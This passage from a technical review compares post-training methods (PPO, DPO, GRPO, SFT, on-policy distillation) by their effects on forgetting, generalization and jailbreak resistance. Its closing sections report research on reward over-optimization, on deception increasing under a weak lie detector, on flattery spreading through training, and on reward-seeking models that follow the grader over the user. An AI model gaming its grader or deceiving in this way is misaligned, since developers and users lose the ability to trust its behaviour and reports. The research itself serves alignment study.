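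Their PPO result was the opposite of Liu's. On the same recorded laundry data, PPO needed tight limits on each update to stay stable and struggled to improve on the starting model. PPO is designed for fresh samples, but these data came from people and several versions of the policy. The two results suggest that PPO works best when new attempts are easy to collect, and that other losses make better use of a small, mixed collection of attempts.

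Still, the study doesn't isolate the effect of using the robot's own attempts. That would require a control that used the same amount of robot time to collect more human demonstrations. People provided the success labels, but they judged each attempt separately against fixed criteria, so this is also evidence from task rewards.

### Preferences between whole attempts

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did use preference pairs. OpenVLA attempted each task many times, and an automatic score ranked the attempts without human comparisons. The score combined task success, the probability the policy gave to its own actions, and penalties, written as formulas by a language model, for problems such as collisions. Training paired high-scoring attempts with low-scoring ones and applied the DPO loss to each whole attempt. The updated policy then generated the next set of attempts.

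On a real robot, GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of attempts across 30 tasks, versus 39.3% for a version of DPO that compared individual steps and 32.3% for imitation. The preferences could also reflect goals other than success. When the score emphasized safety, the real-world collision rate fell from 53% to 30%, and the success rate still rose from 35% to 54%.

In simulation, success rose over several rounds by a total of 9 to 21 points, depending on the type of test, although each round added less. But Zhang and colleagues report no control that trained for equally long on the first round's attempts, so the gain may come partly from extra training. The quality of the ranking clearly mattered, since pairing a random success with a random failure gave an average success rate of 34.6%, compared with 43.1% when the full score was used to rank attempts. Liu's DPO experiment used GRAPE's loss but not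 its detailed score, so PPO's better result there doesn't show that PPO outperforms the complete method.

Collecting two real attempts that start from exactly the same situation is difficult. *FlowPRO* (2026) and *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), which applies the same method, solve this with an operator who watches the current policy and steps in when it makes a mistake. The operator returns the robot to a point before the mistake and demonstrates a better continuation. The robot's attempt becomes the rejected half of the pair, and the operator's demonstration becomes the chosen half. After each round of training, the operator collects new pairs from the updated policy.

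This uses human judgement directly, but only the rejected half of each pair is on-policy. Since the demonstration starts before the mistake, it teaches the robot to avoid the mistake more than to recover from it. *FlowPRO* also adds a term to the loss to account for actions outside the pair, because ordinary DPO can make both the chosen and rejected actions less likely, as it does in text.

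## Does the model generalize further and forget less?

Liu's robot experiments measured *generalization*, which is performance in situations unlike those in training, but not *forgetting*, which is a loss of ability on tasks the model could already do. If developers train a chatbot to summarize forum posts, for example, its summaries of news articles show how well it generalizes, and a drop in its arithmetic scores shows forgetting. The same training can improve one of these abilities and harm the other.

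Most research on these two outcomes compares reinforcement learning with SFT, usually with a program checking the answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about preference training. Only one of the main experiments on forgetting includes an offline preference loss.

### Learning a new task without losing old ones

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use (choosing the right software command for a request). They trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO, which rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a robot model, to pick up a can in simulation, using SFT or a simpler form of reinforcement learning. They then tested the language models on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and programming, and the robot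 model on opening and closing drawers.

A fair comparison of forgetting has to account for how much each model learned, since a model that learns nothing new also forgets nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task while leaving old abilities almost unchanged, whereas SFT's improvements came with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a large loss of old abilities. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when learning chemistry through SFT.

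The SFT examples came from other models: DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, GPT-4o for chemistry and the robot model RT-1 for the can. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, so its solutions were probably very different from what the small Qwen model would write. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a LessWrong forum post, tentatively concludes that training on another model's outputs forces a model into a reasoning style it uses badly. A little training to restore the old style, on data unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance. A model may therefore still have some of the abilities it appears to have forgotten on benchmarks, but no longer use them well.

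### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best one was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

Computing it takes no data from the old tasks, so developers can track it during training.

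The researchers studied forgetting most closely in a toy experiment. They first trained a small network to recognize clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. For the digit task, the network answered by naming a digit, and any even digit was correct for a picture of an even digit, so 0, 4 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The same rule applied to odd digits. The researchers then trained the network further on only the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

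Across roughly 500 trained networks and intermediate checkpoints per method, a single curve based on KL divergence, covering both SFT and reinforcement learning, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34–58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

To test whether a smaller KL divergence causes less forgetting or is only correlated with it, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed labels for the digits that were always correct and changed the network's original answers as little as possible. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on outputs from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. A fixed dataset can therefore preserve old abilities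 as well as fresh samples do, provided that training on it changes the model's outputs only a little.

### Own samples or negative examples?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in using the policy's own samples, but it also pushes down the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training on chemistry with four methods:

| | Trains only on correct answers | Also pushes down wrong answers |
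|---|---|---|
| Current policy's samples | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO, which is similar to DPO but has no reference model, used the SFT answers as chosen responses and an outside model's wrong answers as rejected ones.

1–0 REINFORCE had a trade-off similar to GRPO's, and SimPO's was similar to SFT's. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, also reached the same accuracy with much less KL divergence. So in this experiment, the difference came from the source of the samples, not from penalizing wrong answers.

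The SimPO result is the most direct evidence here about offline preference training, but it comes from one task and one small model. Both responses in each pair also came from outside the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would forget if it trained with DPO on its own fixed samples.

### Why on-policy updates favour nearby solutions

Suppose the network in the toy experiment sees a picture of a 4, for which any even label counts as correct. It gives the label 4 a probability of 0.3, 8 a probability of 0.2, 0 a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the remaining 0.4. If training samples labels from the network and keeps only the correct ones, 50% of the kept labels are 4, 33% are 8 and 17% are 0, which preserves their original ratio. A supervised dataset might instead label every picture of an even digit 0. Both targets are fully accurate, but the first is much closer to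 the network's existing predictions.

To see that no correct target is closer, let $p$ be the network's original distribution and $q$ any distribution that contains only correct answers. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big) - \ln p(\text{correct}).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the total is smallest when the first term is zero, which happens when $q$ keeps the original proportions of the correct answers. In the example, this target has a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ nats from the original distribution, compared with $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ nats for always answering 0.

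Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind lead to the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. They call this preference for nearby solutions RL's razor. The proof assumes a right-or-wrong reward and a mathematically convenient set of policies, and neural networks don't generally satisfy the second assumption. It also concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, although the reverse direction predicted forgetting best. This mismatch is a minor problem, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ still accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment.

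### Own samples, fixed or refreshed

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested whether the samples have to be fresh or only have to come from the model itself, a question Shenfeld's experiments left open. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, MMLU tests general knowledge, and Countdown asks for an equation that turns given numbers into a target number. To measure forgetting, they averaged the drop in accuracy on the other two tasks and on one mathematics and two safety benchmarks.

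They compared SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on correct answers that the model being trained had written before training, and GRPO on fresh samples. The table shows the average drop in percentage points for the two smallest models. A negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Training samples | Trained on IFEval | Trained on MMLU | Trained on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
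| Llama, 1B | From the 70B model | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama, 1B | Own fixed samples | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama, 1B | Fresh, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | From the 70B model | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | Own fixed samples | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | Fresh, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Using the model's own fixed samples reduced forgetting on IFEval but increased it on MMLU. It led to far more forgetting than GRPO in every column, so samples from the initial model are not enough to match GRPO.

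In tests with two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, SFT on samples refreshed once per epoch (one pass through the prompts) matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also came close to GRPO on both learning and forgetting. As in Lanchantin's semi-online experiments, the samples could lag somewhat behind the policy.

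Chen and colleagues also tested whether other parts of GRPO explain its low forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of GRPO's advantage, taught models less than GRPO but mostly caused as little forgetting. On Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, and neither caused any forgetting. With SFT, the same model gained 25.5 points on Countdown but lost an average of 36.4 on the other tasks.

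SFT on Countdown also reduced this model's win rate on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%. After SFT, the model seems more likely to be treating every request as a number puzzle than to have lost all its knowledge, which would fit the LessWrong post's account.

How much a model forgets under SFT also depends on how aggressively it is trained. In Chen's experiments, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small Qwen model improved at school mathematics and forgot little after a mild SFT run, but forgot a lot after a deliberately harsh one.

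### Why a model's own samples become outdated

At first sight, SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples should do nothing at all. The average update at the first step is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

But *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a Qwen model got worse at following instructions after this kind of training. A limited batch of samples never matches the model's probabilities perfectly, so the first update moves the model slightly. The dataset then no longer matches the model, and later updates can move it further. In Chen's experiments, keeping only the correct answers also deliberately pushed the model toward the new task, so the mismatch presumably grew faster.

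*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens in SFT data that contradict the model's confident predictions. Such tokens are rare in a model's own samples. The researchers ignored tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both the model's uncertainty and the probability it gave them, and this nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks. If the result holds more widely, developers could avoid much forgetting without collecting fresh samples.

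### Where the KL explanation falls short

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld's team did, with a correlation of 0.52. Training the small Qwen model on MMLU with its own fixed samples led to a KL divergence of 3.0 and a 14.0-point drop, while training it with the larger model's samples led to a KL divergence of 9.2 but a drop of only 11.9 points. The correlation may be weaker partly because it pools different tasks, since KL divergence reached 1,255 on Countdown but stayed below 62 on the other two. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a clearer exception, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old ability than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence.

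In theory, reinforcement learning could instead forget more than SFT, because it minimizes reverse KL divergence, which is mode-seeking and might therefore abandon old behavior more readily. Chen and colleagues simulated this with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy could form only one curve, it had to move away from the old knowledge to learn the new task, and reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. When the policy had two curves, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other largely in place, while forward KL took probability from the old curve. They argue that a language model is more like the second policy because it has many kinds of behavior. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

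### On-policy training can cause forgetting too

A policy that trains only on its own samples gets no further training on anything it has stopped producing. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by saving successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and using them for SFT. Training on the answers in their original order led to substantially more forgetting than training on them in shuffled order, and the model solved problems in fewer ways.

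Shuffling usually hurt performance in Tang's experiment, but most of that training also made the worse response less likely. Shen's model only imitated successes, and shuffling plausibly kept reinforcing its earlier solutions. Developers can get a similar effect by mixing earlier successes into reinforcement learning, which reduced forgetting in Shen's experiments with comparable or better final accuracy.

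*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to SFT on a series of tasks. Before each new task, the current model answers prompts from earlier tasks, and its best-scoring answers are added to the new training data. Since the model already assigns these answers high probability, training on them pulls it back toward its previous behavior.

### Replacing the reward with a teacher

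If the benefit comes from the policy's own samples, it should survive without a reward. *On-policy distillation* offers a way to check. A smaller model, the student, writes a response, and a teacher model grades every token. In the simplest version, the grade is

$$A_t = \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives its chosen token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the grade is $\ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$ and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8 instead, the grade is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Raising the average grade lowers the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher.

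This resembles DAgger, because the teacher scores states the student has reached by itself. The teacher also gives far more detailed feedback than a single score for the whole response. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began this line of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. The score measures agreement with the teacher at each step, so it doesn't directly test correctness.

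The Qwen3 Technical Report compares two ways to further train an 8-billion-parameter model that initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. Both methods trained on the model's own samples, so the difference shows the value of a good teacher and detailed feedback.

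Thinking Machines' own experiment comes closer to testing the effect of learning from the model's own samples. It started with a model that had been trained to imitate a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60%. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. The company extrapolated the earlier trend and estimated that further imitation would need about two million prompts in total to reach 70%.

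The company also used on-policy distillation to repair forgetting. It wanted Qwen3-8B to learn the contents of internal documents and still follow instructions. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, the rest chat responses from Qwen3-8B | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

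In the last row, the original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher, and the student recovered most of its old behavior without losing what it had learned from the documents. In the mixed training data, chat responses from Qwen3-8B itself preserved chat ability better than those from the larger Qwen3-32B. So training on a fixed set of the model's own samples helped when the goal was to keep the model the same.

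### A model as its own teacher

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) remove the need for a separate teacher. They give a copy of the model a question and an expert's answer, and prompt it to answer in its own way. This copy then grades the responses of the student, which receives only the question. The student learns from the expert's answer without copying it word for word.

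The method depends on the teacher using the answer well while staying close to the model's usual behavior. In a tool-use test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the tasks by itself and all of them after seeing an expert's answer. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the same demonstrations with SFT.

Self-distillation reached higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT and forgot substantially less. When one model learned three tasks in turn, self-distillation preserved each skill, while with SFT the model got worse at each task once training on the next one began. So a model can learn with little forgetting without an explicit reward. But self-distillation changes both the samples and the target, and a target closer to the original model could reduce forgetting by itself.

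Self-distillation can also do harm if the teacher gives bad guidance, even when the samples come from the current policy. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher copy of the model extra information, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Across five models that reason at length before answering, accuracy on competition problems fell by up to 17% of its starting level.

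### Performance on unfamiliar prompts

Evidence on how preference training itself affects generalization goes back to *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared RLHF with SFT. In one test, models trained to summarize forum posts had to summarize news articles. RLHF generalized better, especially when the test inputs were very different from the training data. It also made the outputs much less varied, most clearly when a model answered the same prompt several times. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from the model's own samples, because RLHF also used human preferences that SFT didn't.

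*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tests models under rules that differ from those used in training. In one task, a model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. It might train with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, and be tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In another, it follows directions through real streets. What models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to new rules and new visual conditions, while SFT tended to make them memorize the training rules. SFT was still useful before reinforcement learning because it taught the model a stable answer format.

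Later work suggests that some of this difference comes from how researchers run SFT. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that models lose performance on unfamiliar problems late in SFT. Reinforcement learning then restores that performance, but rarely beats the best earlier SFT checkpoint. Comparing reinforcement learning with the final SFT model can therefore exaggerate its advantage.

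The amount and variety of data matter too. Reinforcement learning may reward many correct answers to the same prompt, while an SFT dataset often contains only one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT generalized much better when it trained on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning did. Answers from a careful mixture of sources also worked substantially better than answers from a single larger model.

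Changing the SFT loss can help even with the same data. The gradient of the usual loss, $-\ln p$, is $-\nabla p / p$, so a token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100, while one with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 2. *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes multiplying each token's loss by its current probability, which cancels this weight. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with ordinary SFT on several difficult benchmarks. On-policy training has a similar effect because the policy rarely samples very unlikely tokens.

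How well SFT works also depends on where the examples come from. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions unlike the training data, the Qwen model trained with SFT even scored higher than the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

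None of these experiments compares online with offline preference training. Tong's image experiments did compare online GRPO with offline DPO. GRPO's advantage on unfamiliar prompts was small and disappeared when DPO trained on more varied prompts.

### How far a teacher's influence extends

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies generalization in on-policy distillation. It distinguishes teachers that come from the same base model as the student from those that come from a different one. In a typical same-origin pair, the teacher is a version of the student trained further with reinforcement learning.

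With same-origin teachers, students that practised only on English mathematics problems approached their teachers' level on Chinese problems, long chains of connected problems and even programming. The difficulty of the practice problems hardly mattered, since students learned as much from problems the teacher had failed in all four attempts as from problems it had solved every time. Students therefore seem to learn the teacher's way of reasoning more than its answers to particular problems.

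Teachers from a different base model improved the student mainly on the kind of prompt used in training. For one 7-billion-parameter student, a stronger teacher from a different base model produced a much weaker result than a teacher from the same one. Li and colleagues also compared the teacher's 16 most probable tokens with the student's at each step. The overlap grew during training when teacher and student shared a base model, but stayed flat or shrank when they didn't.

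Broad transfer can also pass on the teacher's weaknesses. One teacher was strong in mathematics but worse at science than its student, and training the student on that teacher's grades for mathematics answers lowered the student's science score. When two teachers graded different subjects, the student's scores in every subject moved toward those of the teacher that graded more prompts. Li and colleagues warn that undesirable behavior could spread in the same way to subjects that nobody checks during training.

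On-policy training does not reliably preserve or extend ability. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train copies of Qwen3-8B, each on one of three mathematics datasets, then used each trained model to teach a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The students reached 97% of their teachers' average score on familiar benchmarks. On harder competition problems, however, the teachers scored 11.4 points below the original model, and the students scored 8.6 points below it.

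The size of these losses may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues grouped the benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as familiar only if every teacher had kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so at least one teacher had fallen to 97% or less on each unfamiliar benchmark. The losses are still hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, which found almost no forgetting. One difference is that Qwen3-8B was already good at competition problems, so it had more skill to lose from narrow training.

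A better teacher alone didn't remove the problem. When Qwen3-32B taught Qwen3-8B, the student reached 99% of the teacher's score on familiar benchmarks but ended 3 points below its starting level on the harder ones. This fits Li's results, because the two models have different base models. Only combining a more capable teacher with broader training data eliminated the loss.

In a more controlled test, a small model learned arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 steps from a teacher trained on the same range. The student acquired 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of that length, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 steps. Li and Wang compare only forms of on-policy training, so their results don't show whether a student that copied the teacher's own answers would have generalized less.

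## Is the learned behavior harder to break, or easier to game?

The unfamiliar prompts in the previous section were not deliberately hostile, but a safe model also has to withstand *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Training can also go wrong if the score is flawed. Because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, the policy may learn to exploit the flaws instead of doing the task better.

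### Whose answers make a model safer?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared seven sources of preference data for safety training. They used six openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every model first went through SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them from the public safety dataset SafeRLHF, and then through DPO on 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. The prompts stayed the same, but the pairs of responses came from different places:

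- For own samples, the model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst.
- For pooled data, either six models of similar size or those six plus GPT-4o and four larger models answered each prompt. A reward model again picked the best and worst.
- For direct pairs, the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or SafeRLHF's human-preferred answers. The rejected response came from the model being trained, and nobody compared the two.
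- The baseline was SafeRLHF's original pairs, with human labels.

Wang and colleagues then tested the models on harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated 100 responses from each model on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and each 5 counted as a successful attack. Another measure counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of the usual refusal phrases. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

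| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six models | Average by refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer against own | 64 | 56 | 68 | 57 | 86 |
| GPT-4o's answer against own | 56 | 52 | 66 | 54 | 77 |
| Larger model's answer against own | 50 | 62 | 68 | 55 | 85 |
| Pool of six models | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28 | 63 |
| Pool of eleven models | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22 | 36 |
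| SafeRLHF's original pairs | 27 | 25 | 41 | 26 | 74 |
| Own samples | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14 | 54 |

Each of the six models had its lowest rate when it learned from its own samples, according to GPT-4o's ratings. The samples stayed fixed during training, so the experiment tests the effect of whose responses a model learns from, not how recent they are.

The gap between 14% for own samples and 54% for GPT-4o's answers is the most striking but the least informative, because the labelling changed along with the source. Only the pooled data used the same labelling method as the own samples, so the fairer comparison is 14% against 22% or 28%. Some of the gaps behind those averages are small for a test with 100 responses. In three of the six models, own samples did only 2 or 3 points better than the pool of eleven, though they did better in all six.

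By the refusal-phrase measure, however, the pool of eleven did as well as own samples for one model and better for the other five. The two measures can differ widely. One Mistral model trained on the pool of six had a success rate of 89% by refusal phrases and 3% by GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o's rating is probably the better guide to harm, because a response can be harmless without containing a stock refusal. Still, the evidence that own samples beat the best pooled data comes from a single automated judge.

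Wang and colleagues got similar results with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset. Both experiments used a fixed set of requests, which is a weaker test than facing an attacker who keeps adapting to the model.

General benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers repeated the comparison with general prompts from UltraFeedback, each model's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness differed by at most 2 points between data sources.

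### Why direct pairs failed

The DPO loss fell to almost zero within the first few training steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses, but declined slowly when both responses were the model's own samples. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had found a shortcut, so they trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped when both came from the model.

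Their explanation is that the policy learned GPT-4o's style instead of learning when to refuse. DPO's weighting of pairs makes this plausible. If the policy reaches a margin of 5 just by making one style more likely than another, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to $\sigma(-5) \approx 0.007$. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, even if the policy could have learned something about safety from it.

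Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. In pairs that were even harder to separate, the two responses may have differed too little in safety for the model to learn much from them.

However, nobody has identified the shortcut. Wang and colleagues tried removing three likely ones from the pairs that used human-preferred answers. The attack success rate, originally 51%, was 49% after they equalized the average length of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched the responses for relevance.

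Wrong labels could also explain the failure. Direct pairing marks the model's own response as worse even if it is a good refusal, and after safety-focused SFT, many of the model's responses probably were good refusals. DPO then lowers the probability of the wording the model uses to refuse, which can cause the loss of refusals described in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

One comparison in the table fits both explanations. SafeRLHF's original pairs and the direct pairs with human-preferred answers take their chosen responses from the same dataset. Replacing only the rejected responses with the model's own samples raised the average success rate from 26% to 57%. Here, making half of each pair on-policy did far more harm than leaving both halves off-policy. Training only on the direct pairs in which a reward model agrees that the outside answer is safer would help separate the two explanations.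 If wrong labels were the main problem, most of the damage should disappear.

DPO data can weaken safety in ordinary development too. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an openly documented model, through its training stages. Its safety-related values grew stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. The researchers could predict the DPO changes fairly well without any training, from the model's internal activations on the preference data (rank correlation 0.74). This technique might let developers catch harmful preference data before using it, though the study did not compare on-policy and offline training.

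### When the score rises and quality falls

Even carefully labelled comparisons only estimate what people want, so a policy trained on them can over-optimize that estimate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary response 70% of the time, a good one 29.9% of the time and deceptive-looking nonsense 0.1% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the nonsense a 2. The table shows the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective as developers lower $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty.

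| $\beta$ | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) | Good response | Nonsense | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 53% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 75% | 1.8% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 82% | 15% | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 4.74 | 28% | 72% | 1.72 | −0.45 |

The score rises all the way down the table. True value also rises at first, because the policy is mostly replacing ordinary responses with good ones. True value then collapses, but a developer who watched only the score would not notice.

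Measuring this with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a proxy reward model on its labels, a design similar to the one Tang and colleagues later used. They optimized against the proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, by sampling several responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. As optimization increased, the gold score followed a different curve for each method. For both methods, the constants in the curve changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so over-optimization is somewhat predictable.

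Over-optimization can occur whenever a process selects strongly for a flawed score, even without reinforcement learning. For example, picking the highest-scoring of several samples can cause it without training the policy.

Over-optimization also affects offline methods that have no separate reward model, since DPO's implicit reward still comes from a limited set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, another method that trains directly on pairs, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and found over-optimization consistently across methods and model sizes. It also appeared both online and offline in Tang's experiment.

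Online and offline training probably produce bad responses in different ways. In the example above, a batch of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of including the nonsense at least once. If it appears, online training gives it a high score and makes it more common in the next batch. If the nonsense is missing from an offline dataset, training can make it more likely only by accident.

Sampling also makes the problem easier to find and fix if people keep labelling new outputs, as in Ibarz's Atari experiments. But sampling can be the worse choice if the judge stays fixed and has a serious blind spot. In a May 2025 study that used a lie detector to help label preference data, on-policy training led to more deception than offline DPO when the detector was weak.

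### Traits that spread along with the reward

Training can also spread a behavior that the reward doesn't target at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, such as flattery, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

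$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s],$$

where both averages are over the policy's responses before the update. In words, a trait spreads if the responses that show it tend to be the ones that training makes more likely.

Suppose half of a model's responses are flattering, 60% of the flattering responses and 40% of the others are correct, and the reward depends only on correctness. An update that makes each correct response 10% more likely and each incorrect one 10% less likely raises the share of flattering responses from 50% to 51%. This small change can accumulate over hundreds of updates if flattering responses remain more likely to be correct.

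Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. They then used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They measured how often a wrong suggestion swayed the model, and the equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

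The equation holds for any update to the model's probabilities that doesn't introduce previously impossible responses, so it also covers offline DPO. On-policy training picks up correlations from the model's own responses, while training on Wang's direct pairs picked up correlations from the way the researchers built the dataset. Every chosen response in those pairs had an outside author, and every rejected one was the model's own. A trait that distinguished the two authors therefore predicted the label almost perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with safety.

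### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained on many tasks could benefit on almost all of them from working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Such a *reward-seeking* model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so developers can't tell the two apart with ordinary tests.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader or the user by changing what the models believed each prefers. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, stating that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behave. If each copy then writes code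 in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader over the user.

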